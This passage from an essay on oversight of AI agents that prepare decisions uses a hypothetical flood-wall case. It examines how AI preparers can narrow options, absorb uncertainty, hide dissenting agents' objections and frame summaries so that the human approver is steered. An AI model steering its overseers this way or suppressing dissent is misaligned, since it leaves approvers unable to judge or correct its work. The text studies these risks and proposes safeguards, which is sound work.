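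The measure of tone is also crude. The team had another AI model label each text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted a change whenever the labels differed. A peer reviewer of the paper by Alessa and colleagues objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, so a single label may oversimplify them. Another reviewer asked why the study had left out the Qwen and Gemma models, and the team then reported results for one newer model from each family. These two models changed the tone of about 27 percent of product reviews and 42 to 46 percent of news interviews. Their rates were higher than those of three of the four original models on reviews and all four on news. None of the models tested was among the strongest of its time, so the rates may not apply to the systems a city would use today.

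*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered experiment in which people read both a summary and its sources. The researchers showed 278 American adults four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants first saw the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally whichever of the two they hadn't seen. After each stage they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend, both on five-point scales. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries by hand to make a favourable and an unfavourable version of each.

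On average, a summary moved participants' attitudes by 0.64 points in its own direction and their intention to buy by 0.61. The effect on attitudes was much larger when participants read the summary before the reviews. According to the fitted statistical model, an unfavourable summary moved attitudes by about 1.5 points if read first and about 0.6 if read after the reviews, while a favourable one moved them by about 0.3 and 0.15. The reviews had a similar influence in either position, and only they could displace a first impression. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews.

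Participants also said the reviews were more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. An official who sincerely reports that she made up her own mind may therefore be wrong. However, the experiment involved hypothetical purchases, and participants had only four reviews to read. An official has more reason to be careful, but five weeks of working logs are much harder to check.

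A summary can influence readers even if it contains no errors. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes a study in which 1,912 people read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968, either in summaries that GPT-4o wrote by default or in Wikipedia entries. The texts were accurate, but their different framing led to different opinions on social and political issues. The researchers call the effects modest but think they could compound for someone who often gets factual information from chatbots.

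### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for a badly chosen problem is for people to set the question and the measures before the work begins. The city council could require the agents to report property damage, the number of residents who can't leave, and the effect on the next town downstream, and to ask for consent before changing any of these measures. People can choose badly too. The employer defined good staff by predicted sales, and in another of Passi and Barocas's examples, university administrators split a poor student's $20,000 scholarship into four discounts to attract wealthier applicants. With several measures, somebody also has to decide how much each one counts, and if the council leaves that to the agents, they will still make much of the decision.

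Access to the sources helps when the brief presents selected facts, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the official should read some of the sources before she reads the brief. She could read a few of the nine agents' assessments, chosen at random so that the preparer doesn't pick them. Two of the nine contain objections, so she has a 42 percent chance of seeing at least one objection if she reads two assessments and a 72 percent chance if she reads four. She still has to recognise that the objection is important.

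People may not use the information available to them, and it may not help if they do. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, students who opened at most one card of background information showed a 19-point gap between the two wordings, while those who opened more showed no clear gap. But the students chose how many cards to open, so the careful ones may already have been harder to sway.

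The city could also commission a second brief from someone who hasn't seen the first. In the persuasion example, a measure that passes the preparer's test has a 50 percent chance of working. Suppose an independent engineer then tests it with a method that is right 80 percent of the time, and the official approves it only if it passes both tests. The official then judges 48 of the 60 measures that pass the first test correctly and correctly refuses the other 40, so she is right 88 percent of the time instead of 70.

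That gain depends on the second test's errors being independent of the first's. If the engineer reuses the preparer's data, or a second group of agents runs on the same AI model, both tests may miss the same fault, and their agreement will make the official more confident without making her more accurate. Advisers with different interests can help. Yachbes and Tardos summarize a 2025 model by Collina and colleagues in which a person consults several AI systems, each misaligned in a different way. Competition among the systems can serve that person about as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would, provided that some weighted mix of the systems' goals comes close to the person's own. A city could try to meet that condition by having one brief written on behalf of the downstream town and another on behalf of the residents of the low-lying homes. It would gain little by asking a second team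 to find the measure that prevents the most property damage per million spent, because a competent team would recommend the wall again.

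## How cutting the options moves the decision

By the time the official reads her brief, the agents have dropped nine of the twelve flood measures. Even if the brief described the other three neutrally and included every relevant fact about them, she could not choose any of the nine it omits.

Political scientists were slow to count this as power. Around 1960, many who studied American cities looked at disputed decisions and noted who got their way. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method overlooks people who keep an issue from ever reaching a decision. One of their examples was a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal. The minutes of that meeting would show no conflict or winner. Critics replied that nobody can study decisions that never happened, but this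 is less of a problem with the flood agents because their logs list every measure they dropped.

### The height of a wall

In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of what a person gains by controlling the options. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, traces the model to budget decisions in which an official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure that voters can only accept or reject.

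To apply the model to the city, suppose the only open question is the height of the wall. The old wall is 2 m high and stays if the official refuses. The official wants 5 m and the preparer wants 9 m. Each cares only about how far the result is from their own ideal, and the preparer knows the official's.

The official wants a 5 m wall and the old one is 2 m, so she will accept anything from 2 m to 8 m. An 8 m wall is 3 m too high for her, which is as bad as the old wall being 3 m too low. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, give the general rule that an approver whose ideal is p, facing a lower default q, accepts anything between q and 2p − q. The preparer therefore proposes 8 m and she signs, though she is no better off than if she had refused.

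The result depends heavily on the default:

| Height if she refuses | She accepts | Preparer proposes | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 to 10 m | 9 m | 4 m |
| 2 m | 2 to 8 m | 8 m | 3 m |
| 4 m | 4 to 6 m | 6 m | 1 m |
| 5 m | only 5 m | nothing | 0 m |

If refusal would leave the city with no wall, perhaps because inspectors have condemned the old one, the preparer gets the full 9 m. Between 1 m and 5 m, each extra metre on the old wall takes a metre off the new one, even though the official has the same legal power in every row.

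A veto guarantees its holder only the default outcome. Whoever writes the proposal can keep most or all of the gain beyond that, so a preparer can benefit as much from a default that gets worse with delay as from a good argument. The veto still has some effect, even though the approver never refuses anything. With a 2 m default, the preparer builds 8 m, but would build 9 m without her. As with the surveillance court, a lack of refusals doesn't prove that the approver is powerless. Cameron and McCarty add that studies of real institutions have supported many predictions from models of this kind.

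A shortlist doesn't help the approver if the preparer writes all of it. If she is offered walls of 8, 11 and 12 m, she picks 8 m and may feel that she has chosen. She would do much better if anyone other than the preparer could add a 5 m wall to the list.

### Proposing again

Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that she gains nothing by refusing 8 m and waiting for a better offer, as long as the preparer knows what she wants. In the last possible round, the preparer will propose 8 m. If she refuses in the round before that, she gets either the old wall or 8 m, which she likes equally little, so the preparer can propose 8 m in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

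Repetition can make the preparer much stronger when a committee decides by majority vote. In the model of Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, one person makes all the proposals. The committee votes on each proposal against the current default, the winner becomes the new default, and whatever stands after the last round takes effect. One of their examples has four options, which we can turn into flood measures. The preparer prefers the new wall, then the basin, then the pumping station, and likes the old wall least. The three committee members rank the options as follows:

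| Member | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old wall | New wall | Basin | Pumping station |
| B | Basin | Pumping station | Old wall | New wall |
| C | Pumping station | Old wall | New wall | Basin |

The old wall is the default, and there are three rounds. The preparer first proposes the pumping station, which B and C prefer to the old wall. It then proposes the basin, which A and B prefer to the pumping station. Finally, it proposes the new wall, which A and C prefer to the basin. The city builds the new wall, although all three members prefer the old one.

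Members who can see this coming still don't stop it. If they reject the pumping station in the first round, the preparer can use the two remaining rounds to get the basin. If they accept it, the result will be the new wall. A and C prefer the new wall to the basin, so they vote for the pumping station. They carry the later votes for the same reason.

The preparer can do this only if every option except its favourite has an alternative that both the preparer and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that in a standard model this condition almost always holds when the options differ in at least three respects, such as height, cost and location. It also holds when the preparer can attach payments or local projects to a proposal, as long as no member has a veto. The preparer must also be able to choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, and have enough rounds before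 a known deadline. If voting could go on until a proposal failed or the preparer stopped, the preparer in this example would get only the pumping station. Ali and colleagues observe that a preparer may therefore gain by inventing a deadline.

Duggan and Ma (2017), in *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, study a procedure with no deadline, in which the preparer can keep making proposals until one is accepted, and that one is final. They find that patient voters may accept something worse than the default because they fear an even worse proposal later. A single official with a veto doesn't have to accept anything worse than the default, with or without a deadline, because she can always insist on keeping it.

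In the 1970s, Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried out agenda control on a flying club they belonged to, which had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. They designed the order in which the meeting would vote on the parts of the question, and the club chose the fleet that Plott and Levine wanted. This one meeting is weak evidence, because nobody knows what the same members would have chosen under another agenda. In 1978 the two reported laboratory experiments in which the agenda also influenced the choices of committees whose members earned different amounts depending on which option won.

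### An approver who keeps her limit private

So far the preparer has known what the official wants. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study repeated proposals to an approver whose preferences are private. Suppose the official wants either 5 m or 7 m, and only she knows which. If she wants 7 m, she would accept 9 m rather than keep the old wall. But if she refuses, the preparer may conclude that she wants 5 m and propose 8 m instead, so she has a reason to refuse and wait. When her ideal could lie anywhere in a range and both sides are patient, the preparer may lower its proposals so quickly that she gets roughly the wall she wants, unless her preference is extreme.

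The preparer can respond with what the three economists call leapfrogging. It first proposes a wall of just under 5 m. An official who wants 5 m accepts. One who wants 7 m refuses, because to her such a wall is no better than one of 9 m, and the preparer learns from her refusal that it can hold out for 9 m. On average, this yields a higher wall than offering 8 m to both if the chance that the official wants 7 m is above 75 percent. Both patterns are consistent with rational behaviour on each side, and which occurs depends on what the two sides expect of each other.

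So an approver can gain by not telling the preparer the worst proposal she would sign. This helps less if the preparer can estimate her limit from years of her past decisions.

### Candidates nobody sees

In hiring, a cut can remove candidates from human judgment altogether. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, examined a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. In its existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager separately score each CV on a four-grade scale, then meet to agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates take a personality test and are interviewed, and the hiring manager makes the final choice after reference checks.

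The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks the candidates. The researchers modelled three ways to fit it into the process. In the most limited, it only screens out applicants who lack a mandatory qualification, and people assess everyone else as before. In the second, its scores replace those of the recruiter and the manager, who still meet and can consider every candidate on the ranked list. In the third, there is no meeting. Candidates above a threshold go on to the test and interview, and the rest are rejected, "unseen by any human assessor".

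All three designs use the same software, and in each the hiring manager picks who gets the job. Suppose 200 people apply and the threshold lets 20 through. In the third design, the manager has a real choice among those 20 but no say over the other 180. She can reject all 20, but that doesn't bring back any of the others. According to the researchers' analysis, a recruiter in this design could no longer say whether an excluded candidate met the criteria or verify that the process had treated candidates consistently.

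They are also wary of the second design. People who have scored the CVs themselves arrive at the meeting with opinions, but for people who haven't, the natural starting point is the AI ranking. Accepting it takes no effort, while overriding it means reading each candidate's detailed scores.

This analysis models a system that the municipality had not yet installed, so it shows who could see what, but not whether the tool would have rejected good people. Brännström also co-owns the firm that carried out the paid assessment on which the research draws. The human process was also flawed, because nobody formally recorded the grounds for choosing the shortlist. Someone handling an appeal therefore could not check from the records whether the recruiters had followed the procedure, but could at least partly do so with the tool's records.

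### Padding the list

A preparer can also steer the choice by adding an option. Suppose the new wall would protect 900 homes for 30 million and the basin 700 homes for 20 million. The preparer adds a second wall design that would protect 850 homes for 32 million. Nobody should choose it, because the first wall protects more homes for less money, but including it can make the first wall look like a good buy. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that adding such an option, called a decoy, can increase the share of people who choose the option that beats it.

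Later experiments made the effect look less general. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or verbal descriptions of the options instead of numbers. That gives little reason to expect the official to escape the effect, because the brief compares the options in a short table.

A cruder way to pad the list is to surround the favoured option with impossible ones. Henry Kissinger complained in his memoirs of papers that offered a choice between nuclear war, surrender and the present policy. An experienced reader will notice alternatives that absurd, but is less likely to notice that a proposed basin needs land the city no longer owns.

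### The case for a shorter list

Giving the official all twelve measures would remove the preparer's influence over the list, but it could also leave her worse off. In a 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped when it held 6 jams, 30 percent later bought one, compared with 3 percent of those who stopped when it held 24. But a 2010 review of 50 experiments on choice overload, by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues, found an average effect close to zero. Later work suggests that overload is more likely when the options are complex and people have no clear preference beforehand. Both conditions could easily apply to an official comparing twelve flood measures.

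The best evidence for narrowing people's options comes from experiments in which they could not override the limits. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. On each turn, the player chose which burning tile of a map to deal with. An AI agent scored every possible move, and the system let the player choose only among moves that scored close enough to the best one. The cutoff could be adjusted to allow anything from only the top-scoring move to every move.

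At the best setting, players scored about 30 percent higher than people who played without help, and over 2 percent higher than the AI agent playing alone. By these figures, the agent alone would have beaten unaided players by roughly 27 percent, so most of the improvement came from the agent. The players added a little more, without having to judge when to trust the agent. Straitouri and colleagues summarize earlier studies that found a similar result for classification, the task of assigning a case to the right category. Experts who had to choose from a prediction set, a set of answers that an algorithm had selected, were more accurate than either the experts or the algorithm alone.

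The researchers' algorithm chooses the width of the list by trying several widths, measuring how well people do with each, discarding the ranges that do badly and searching more finely in the rest. This works because the game has a score that everyone accepts and because people can play it thousands of times. The city can't tune its shortlist this way because it will build only one wall, may wait decades for a flood that tests it, and has no agreed measure of a good result. A municipality that hires hundreds of people a year could come closer, but it would learn only how the people it hired turned out.

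Suppose the official would find the measure that is best by her own standards 40 percent of the time when comparing all twelve, and 80 percent of the time when comparing three that include it. Cutting the list to three then improves her chance of finding that measure only if the agents keep it more than half the time. If they share her aims and keep it 90 percent of the time, her chance rises to 72 percent. If they rank by property damage while she cares most about residents who can't leave their homes, and they keep it only 30 percent of the time, her chance falls to 24 percent, even though the shorter list would still feel easier to use.

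An official needs little trust in an agent to let it drop a measure that costs more than another and is worse in every respect the city cares about, because the official would have no reason to choose that measure. But buying the lowest-lying homes, though expensive for each building it spares, may be the best measure for the people who live there. An agent that removes this option has made the official's decision about how to weigh money against those people's interests.

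### Keeping the cut open to challenge

The most direct protection is for people to decide how the preparer may cut the list. The council could let the agents drop a measure only if another is at least as good on cost, property damage and the number of stranded residents, and require a person's consent for any further cut. This may leave seven or eight measures. The council must then either accept a long list or adopt a stricter rule that reflects its own priorities. It can publish that stricter rule without revealing the worst proposal the official would accept.

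Next, the brief should list the measures the agents discarded, with one line on why each failed and what would have to change for it to return. For nine measures this takes half a page. An entry such as "Buying the lowest-lying homes: highest cost per building" would tell the official that the option existed and which criterion removed it. The municipality in Brännström and colleagues' study did something similar after the assessment, when it began to log its informal decisions. But a written reason may be a rationalization written after the decision, and an AI system can very easily produce hundreds of plausible ones.

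One way to check the narrowing is to inspect the discarded options. Nobody can review all 180 rejected applicants, but a recruiter could assess 20 at random without seeing their AI scores. If the tool has wrongly rejected 9 of the 180, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them. Repeated over many vacancies, such checks would show how often the tool rejects good candidates, and the case for narrowing depends on that rate. Sampling works much less well for a single flood plan with nine discarded options, where it makes more sense to read all nine.

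All these measures tell the official more about her options, but if she can still only say yes or no, the preparer can keep proposing 8 m. With a right to amend, she could change 8 m to 5 m and sign, which would remove the preparer's advantage in the model. In practice, she may not know whether a 5 m wall would stand on that ground, so the right is of little use without an engineer who works for her.

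A right to send the proposal back is easier to use but weaker. Primo's result implies that a preparer who knows the official's preferences can propose the 8 m wall again every time. The official needs to be able to send it back with an instruction, such as "prepare a 5 m wall and the purchase of the lowest-lying homes to the same standard as this one".

Even with a right to amend, she can act only if somebody brings her a proposal. Suppose the old wall were 6 m high. The preparer, which wants 9 m, knows that she would amend any plan to 5 m, so its best option is to propose nothing. The wall then stays at 6 m without her ever deciding, and the record contains no disagreement, as with Bachrach and Baratz's silent professor. To prevent this, the city would have to let her put the question on the agenda herself.

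## How disagreement disappears before sign-off

Two of the nine flood agents objected to the wall. The coordinating agent had nine assessments and two pages to fill, so it passed on its conclusion and left the assessments in the logs, unintentionally hiding the disagreement.

In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon called this process uncertainty absorption. It occurs when someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipient can hardly judge whether the inferences are correct and mostly has to trust whoever made them. March and Simon therefore thought that the people who absorb an organisation's uncertainty gain influence over what it does.

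In the flood case, the doubt about the ground could disappear in three steps. One agent estimates a 30 percent chance that the eastern stretch will sink under a higher wall. A second agent compiles the engineering results and writes that the ground is "probably adequate". The coordinating agent then has to fill in a table's feasibility column, and enters "feasible". Each summary is reasonable given what the agent received, but the official would also have read "feasible" if the risk had been 1 percent.

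Some absorption is necessary, but the official can't tell how much doubt the preparers have removed.

### What a vote count would tell her

Suppose each of the nine agents votes on whether the wall is better than the basin. Each is right 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. Each vote for the wall then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote against divides them by 4. If s agents vote for the wall, the odds that it is better are 4^(2s − 9) to 1.

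| Votes for and against | Odds that the wall is better | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 262,144 to 1 | over 99.99% |
| 7–2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 6–3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 5–4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4–5 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The last row can also lead to a recommendation for the wall. Suppose the agents work in three groups of three, and each group reports only its majority view. Two groups favour the wall by 2–1, and the third opposes it by 3–0. The wall wins, although four agents support it and five oppose it. The recommendation then has a 20 percent chance of being right. In all five cases, the official reads "We recommend the wall."

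Grouping the agents does little harm on average. A direct vote of all nine would be right 98 percent of the time and the grouped vote 97 percent. Grouping would let a minority of four prevail in about 1 decision in 56. But even with a direct vote, about 1 decision in 12 would be a 5–4 split. An official who knew the vote was 5–4 might order another study, whereas she would have little reason to delay after a 9–0 vote.

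The arithmetic assumes that all nine agents judged the same question on their own evidence. By the table, the real flood agents' 7–2 split would make the wall almost certainly the right choice. But if the only agent that examined the eastern ground was a dissenter, the seven supporters have no evidence about it, and their votes shouldn't override that agent's finding.

It also assumes independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this assumption with nine AI models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

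independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. By the same formula, adding more such judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9 percent of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent. Some of these errors may be defensible, since the test deliberately included items on which people disagree.

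Kohli's judges ran on different models. The errors of nine agents that run on one model may be even more closely linked, though this experiment did not test that. Suppose that in 10 percent of cases a flaw in the shared model makes all nine agents wrong together. In the other 90 percent they err independently and each is right 8 times out of 9, which keeps each agent's overall accuracy at 80 percent. They are then unanimous and right in 31 percent of all cases, and unanimous and wrong in 10 percent, so a 9–0 recommendation is right only 76 percent of the time. A 5–4 recommendation is right 89 percent of the time, because a split vote rules out the shared flaw. Real flaws seldom make every agent wrong together, but unanimity among copies of one model still deserves less confidence than the table suggests.

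### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the joints between each rocket's segments and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest launch so far. The overnight forecast was well below freezing.

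The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that managers at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters challenged the advice on a conference call. Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launch, without polling the engineers. The company faxed NASA a page that recommended launching and called the temperature data inconclusive, but did not mention that engineers still objected.

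The higher-level NASA officials who approved the launch had not been on the call. According to the Commission, they did not know that the contractor had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, that its engineers still opposed the launch after the managers changed their position, or that the joints had a recent history of problems. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

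The disagreement disappeared first at Thiokol, where four managers turned an unresolved argument into a company position. It disappeared again at NASA, where the managers on the call considered the matter settled at their level and did not report it to the officials above them.

The Commission wrote with hindsight, and the engineers' case was harder to make that night than it looks now. The people on the call compared only flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, including a warm one. The Commission added the flights without damage and found a much clearer link between cold and damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. Nobody can know whether a senior official who heard about the objection would have asked for that comparison, but one who heard that everyone agreed would have had no reason to.

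### Medical teams of AI agents

AI systems that imitate a medical team can lose disagreements in similar ways. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined six such systems in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. Typically, several agents, some with roles such as radiologist or surgeon, analyse and discuss a case, and then another agent or a vote produces the final answer. The researchers built MedAgentAudit, which uses a separate AI model to check the discussion at fixed steps for ten kinds of failure. They ran it on 14,400 cases.

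In 5.11 percent of cases, a correct minority view lost to an incorrect majority. In one such case, involving a brain scan, an agent acting as a radiologist recognised that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, were larger than normal, but the final answer followed two agents that considered them normal.

Authority bias was more common, affecting 28.76 percent of cases. The researchers use the term when a deciding agent accepts a claim because of who made it or how expert it sounds, without checking it against the case. For one pelvic scan, two specialists kept the same answer in the second round, but the deciding agent followed the agent labeled as a radiologist. All agents in a system ran on the same AI model, so the radiology agent had no training that the others lacked.

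Agents can also disagree while voting the same way. In another case, three specialists all chose option E but relied on incompatible rules for assessing cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that combined their views treated the conflict as a difference in terminology. A clinician who saw only the 3–0 vote would have thought the answer better supported than it was. Zhu and colleagues found neglected contradictions of this kind in 5.48 percent of cases.

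The 5.11 percent figure covers all cases, including those in which every agent agreed from the start, so it doesn't measure how often a correct minority loses when there is one. Suppression rose from just under 4 percent when a deciding agent first combined the views to between 17 and 19 percent in the second and third rounds. Longer discussion may not be the cause of this rise. Several of the systems continue only while the agents disagree, so the cases that reach later rounds are probably harder.

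To measure the auditor's own mistakes, the researchers had three clinicians judge each of 200 steps it had flagged as failures and 200 it had cleared. By majority, the clinicians rejected 48 of the flags (24 percent) and found a failure in 6 of the cleared steps (3 percent). If those rates applied equally to every kind of failure, the corrected figure would be about 24 percent for authority bias and about 7 percent for suppressed minorities. The second figure goes up because the auditor clears so many cases that the failures missed in 3 percent of them would outnumber the false alarms. Both corrections are rough, since the error rates combine all ten kinds of failure and apply to single steps instead of whole cases.

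### How much disagreement is normal

An official who learned that her agents had disagreed would often be mistaken to conclude that something had gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) show why in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. Under Condorcet's 1785 theorem, adding independent advisers who are right more often than not makes their majority more reliable. The researchers point out that adding advisers also makes it more likely that the user will see them disagree.

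Visible dissent here means a vote with at least two advisers on each side. If nine independent advisers are each right 80 percent of the time, 56 percent of their votes will show visible dissent, even though the majority is right in 98 percent of them. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but 61 percent of votes still show visible dissent.

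When advisers are at least 80 percent accurate, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split, however many advisers there are. Below 80 percent, a visible split becomes more likely once the panel is large enough. This happens with 14 advisers at 70 percent accuracy and with 6 at 60 percent.

The vote margin still indicates how likely the majority is to be right. In a panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8–6. An official is therefore right to be more cautious after a narrow vote, but wrong to distrust every split vote.

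The formula can also help the city notice missing dissent. If agents known to be 80 percent accurate visibly split on only 10 of a hundred decisions, the city should suspect that they share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortfall a dissent deficit and caution that easy questions and unequal accuracy can also reduce splits. The city would have to check the agents' original votes, because a coordinating agent that drops dissents would produce the same pattern in the briefs.

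These results come from mathematics and simulation, with no data on how people respond to the splits. They also apply only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the wall would send more water to the next town. They don't cover whether the city may accept that harm to protect its own residents, so even a 9–0 vote among agents wouldn't settle that question.

### Remedies during the work

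The easiest remedy is a blind first vote, in which every agent records its answer before seeing anyone else's. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that people's estimates became more alike when they could see one another's, but the group did not become more accurate. Sasahara and colleagues cite similar work on AI models, which sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a simulated consensus for it. They made fewer of these errors when a peer argued for the correct answer.

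A blind vote records each agent's view before any such pressure begins, so an auditor can compare those views with the final recommendation. But it can't make the agents independent. Kohli's nine judges never saw one another's answers, yet together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with authentic dissent, in which someone argues for what they really believe. Groups with an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of the devil's advocate. The experiment measured the ideas people had after hearing dissent, so it doesn't show that a devil's advocate is useless. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a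 devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation.

An AI agent instructed to oppose the wall is a devil's advocate. It may find a real fault, but it would have objected even if there were none, so the official learns little from the fact that it objected. An objection from the agent whose job was to assess the ground is stronger evidence, because that agent was free to approve the wall. Developers can also have AI systems debate each other, though the value of the debate depends on what training has taught them to argue for.

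Neither technique helps when the preparers agree because each lacks part of the evidence. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in 1985 with groups of four students who had to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. When every member had read the full profiles, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the experimenters divided the facts in that candidate's favour so that no member saw most of them. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The groups could have recovered the full profile by pooling what they knew, but they talked mainly about the facts they already shared.

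Suppose that in the flood case, all nine agents know the same four advantages of the wall. The basin has six equally important advantages, but a different agent knows each one. Six agents therefore compare four advantages with one, three compare four with none, and all nine vote for the wall. If they combined their evidence, the basin would win by six advantages to four. Because the vote is unanimous, the official could check the count and look for dissents and still find nothing wrong.

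The effect is well established in people. A 2012 review of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups did better when their members disagreed at the start, even if nobody initially favoured the best option. AI agents can exchange whole files more easily than people can, but a system that gives each agent its own task and documents recreates the problem. The city could have each agent list the facts it relied on, and give the combined list to an agent that hasn't voted. This works only if the lists include facts that count against the agents' own recommendations.

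### Remedies in what the approver receives

Reporting the vote would let the official see the disagreement that the coordinating agent now hides. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use that information. Across their experiments, 348 participants answered 50 questions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave an initial answer, read the advice of one, three or five simple AI models that were each right 70 percent of the time, and then answered again.

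With three advisers, the effect of a single dissent was large and worked in both directions. These are the averages for the income questions:

| | All three advisers agreed | One adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Participant right, majority wrong: kept the right answer | 21% | 60% |
| Participant wrong, majority right: switched to the right answer | 90% | 46% |

The same pattern appeared in questions about reoffending and dating. A reported dissent therefore protects people from a wrong majority, but also makes them less willing to follow a correct one. With five advisers, participants became more accurate after advice when the advisers split 4–1, but did not clearly improve when they split 3–2. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion.

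The splits arose from the cases rather than from random assignment. A case that divides the advisers may also be harder for a person, so the figures don't isolate the effect of seeing a dissent. Participants also had far less at stake than an official deciding about a flood wall. Still, the results are a good reason not to print "5–4" on a brief without saying how often such votes have been right.

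She also cannot tell from a number why the minority disagreed. If the brief includes the dissenting reasons, she can judge them and decide whether to ask for another test. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving clinicians these reasons along with the vote, though they did not test whether this leads to better decisions. One well-known case suggests that dissent may not change the decision even when it is written down. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not find a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Congress authorised the war later that month, although the dissent was available and turned out to be right. Still, a written dissent lets people see afterwards what the approver could have known.

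Attached dissents still pass through whoever assembles the brief. A direct line would let dissenters reach the approver without the assembler's consent. The Thiokol engineers had no effective line of this kind on the night before the Challenger launch. The US State Department created one for its staff in 1971, the Dissent Channel, through which they can send the department's leadership their objections. That April, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, sent a protest by about twenty American officials against Washington's silence over killings by the Pakistani army. The protest reached Washington, but the policy did not change, and the Nixon administration removed Blood from his post.

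Such cases can't show how well direct lines work in general, because objections that quietly stop bad plans rarely become widely known. They do show that a channel alone gives people little protection. AI agents have no careers to lose, so this obstacle is smaller for them, but they could also send objections with almost no effort.

### Would she drown in objections?

One serious objection is that preparers are supposed to settle disputes, and that an official who sees every one of them will stop reading. Nine good agents will split visibly on more than half of the questions they vote on, and a five-week study contains hundreds of questions. Tsuchiya and Baba's 3–2 panels suggest that people can fail to benefit from disagreement even when they see only five opinions. In Guo and Spiess's simulation of house prices, ten well-chosen facts were more useful than all 43, which also suggests that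 including everything would be a mistake.

The official needs to see only the disputes that could change her decision. Suppose the agents also disagree about the diameter of a drain, and there is a 40 percent chance that the wrong choice wastes 50,000. The expected loss is 20,000. The ground dispute involves a 30 percent chance of losing a wall that costs 30 million, an expected loss of 9 million, so it belongs on the first page even if eight agents think the ground is sound. Test drilling for 200,000 could be well worth the delay.

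If the coordinating agent does this sorting, the same doubts can disappear again. The city could instead let the dissenting agents choose. Any agent that thinks its objection, if true, would change the official's decision could add up to 50 words to the brief. The coordinating agent could answer those words but not edit or remove them. Nine agents could add at most 450 words, or about one page. Routine disputes would stay in the logs, where an auditor could read a random sample to check that the agents aren't leaving important ones out of the brief.

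Under this limit, an agent may misjudge which of its doubts matters most, or use its 50 words in every brief until the official learns to skip them. A city that prepares many decisions can track how often each agent's objections hold up on further study, and adjust the rule. Sasahara and colleagues propose that any system that merges its advisers' views into a single answer should still show a minority warning if it points to a serious risk. In the flood case, the two objections would take up less than a third of a page.

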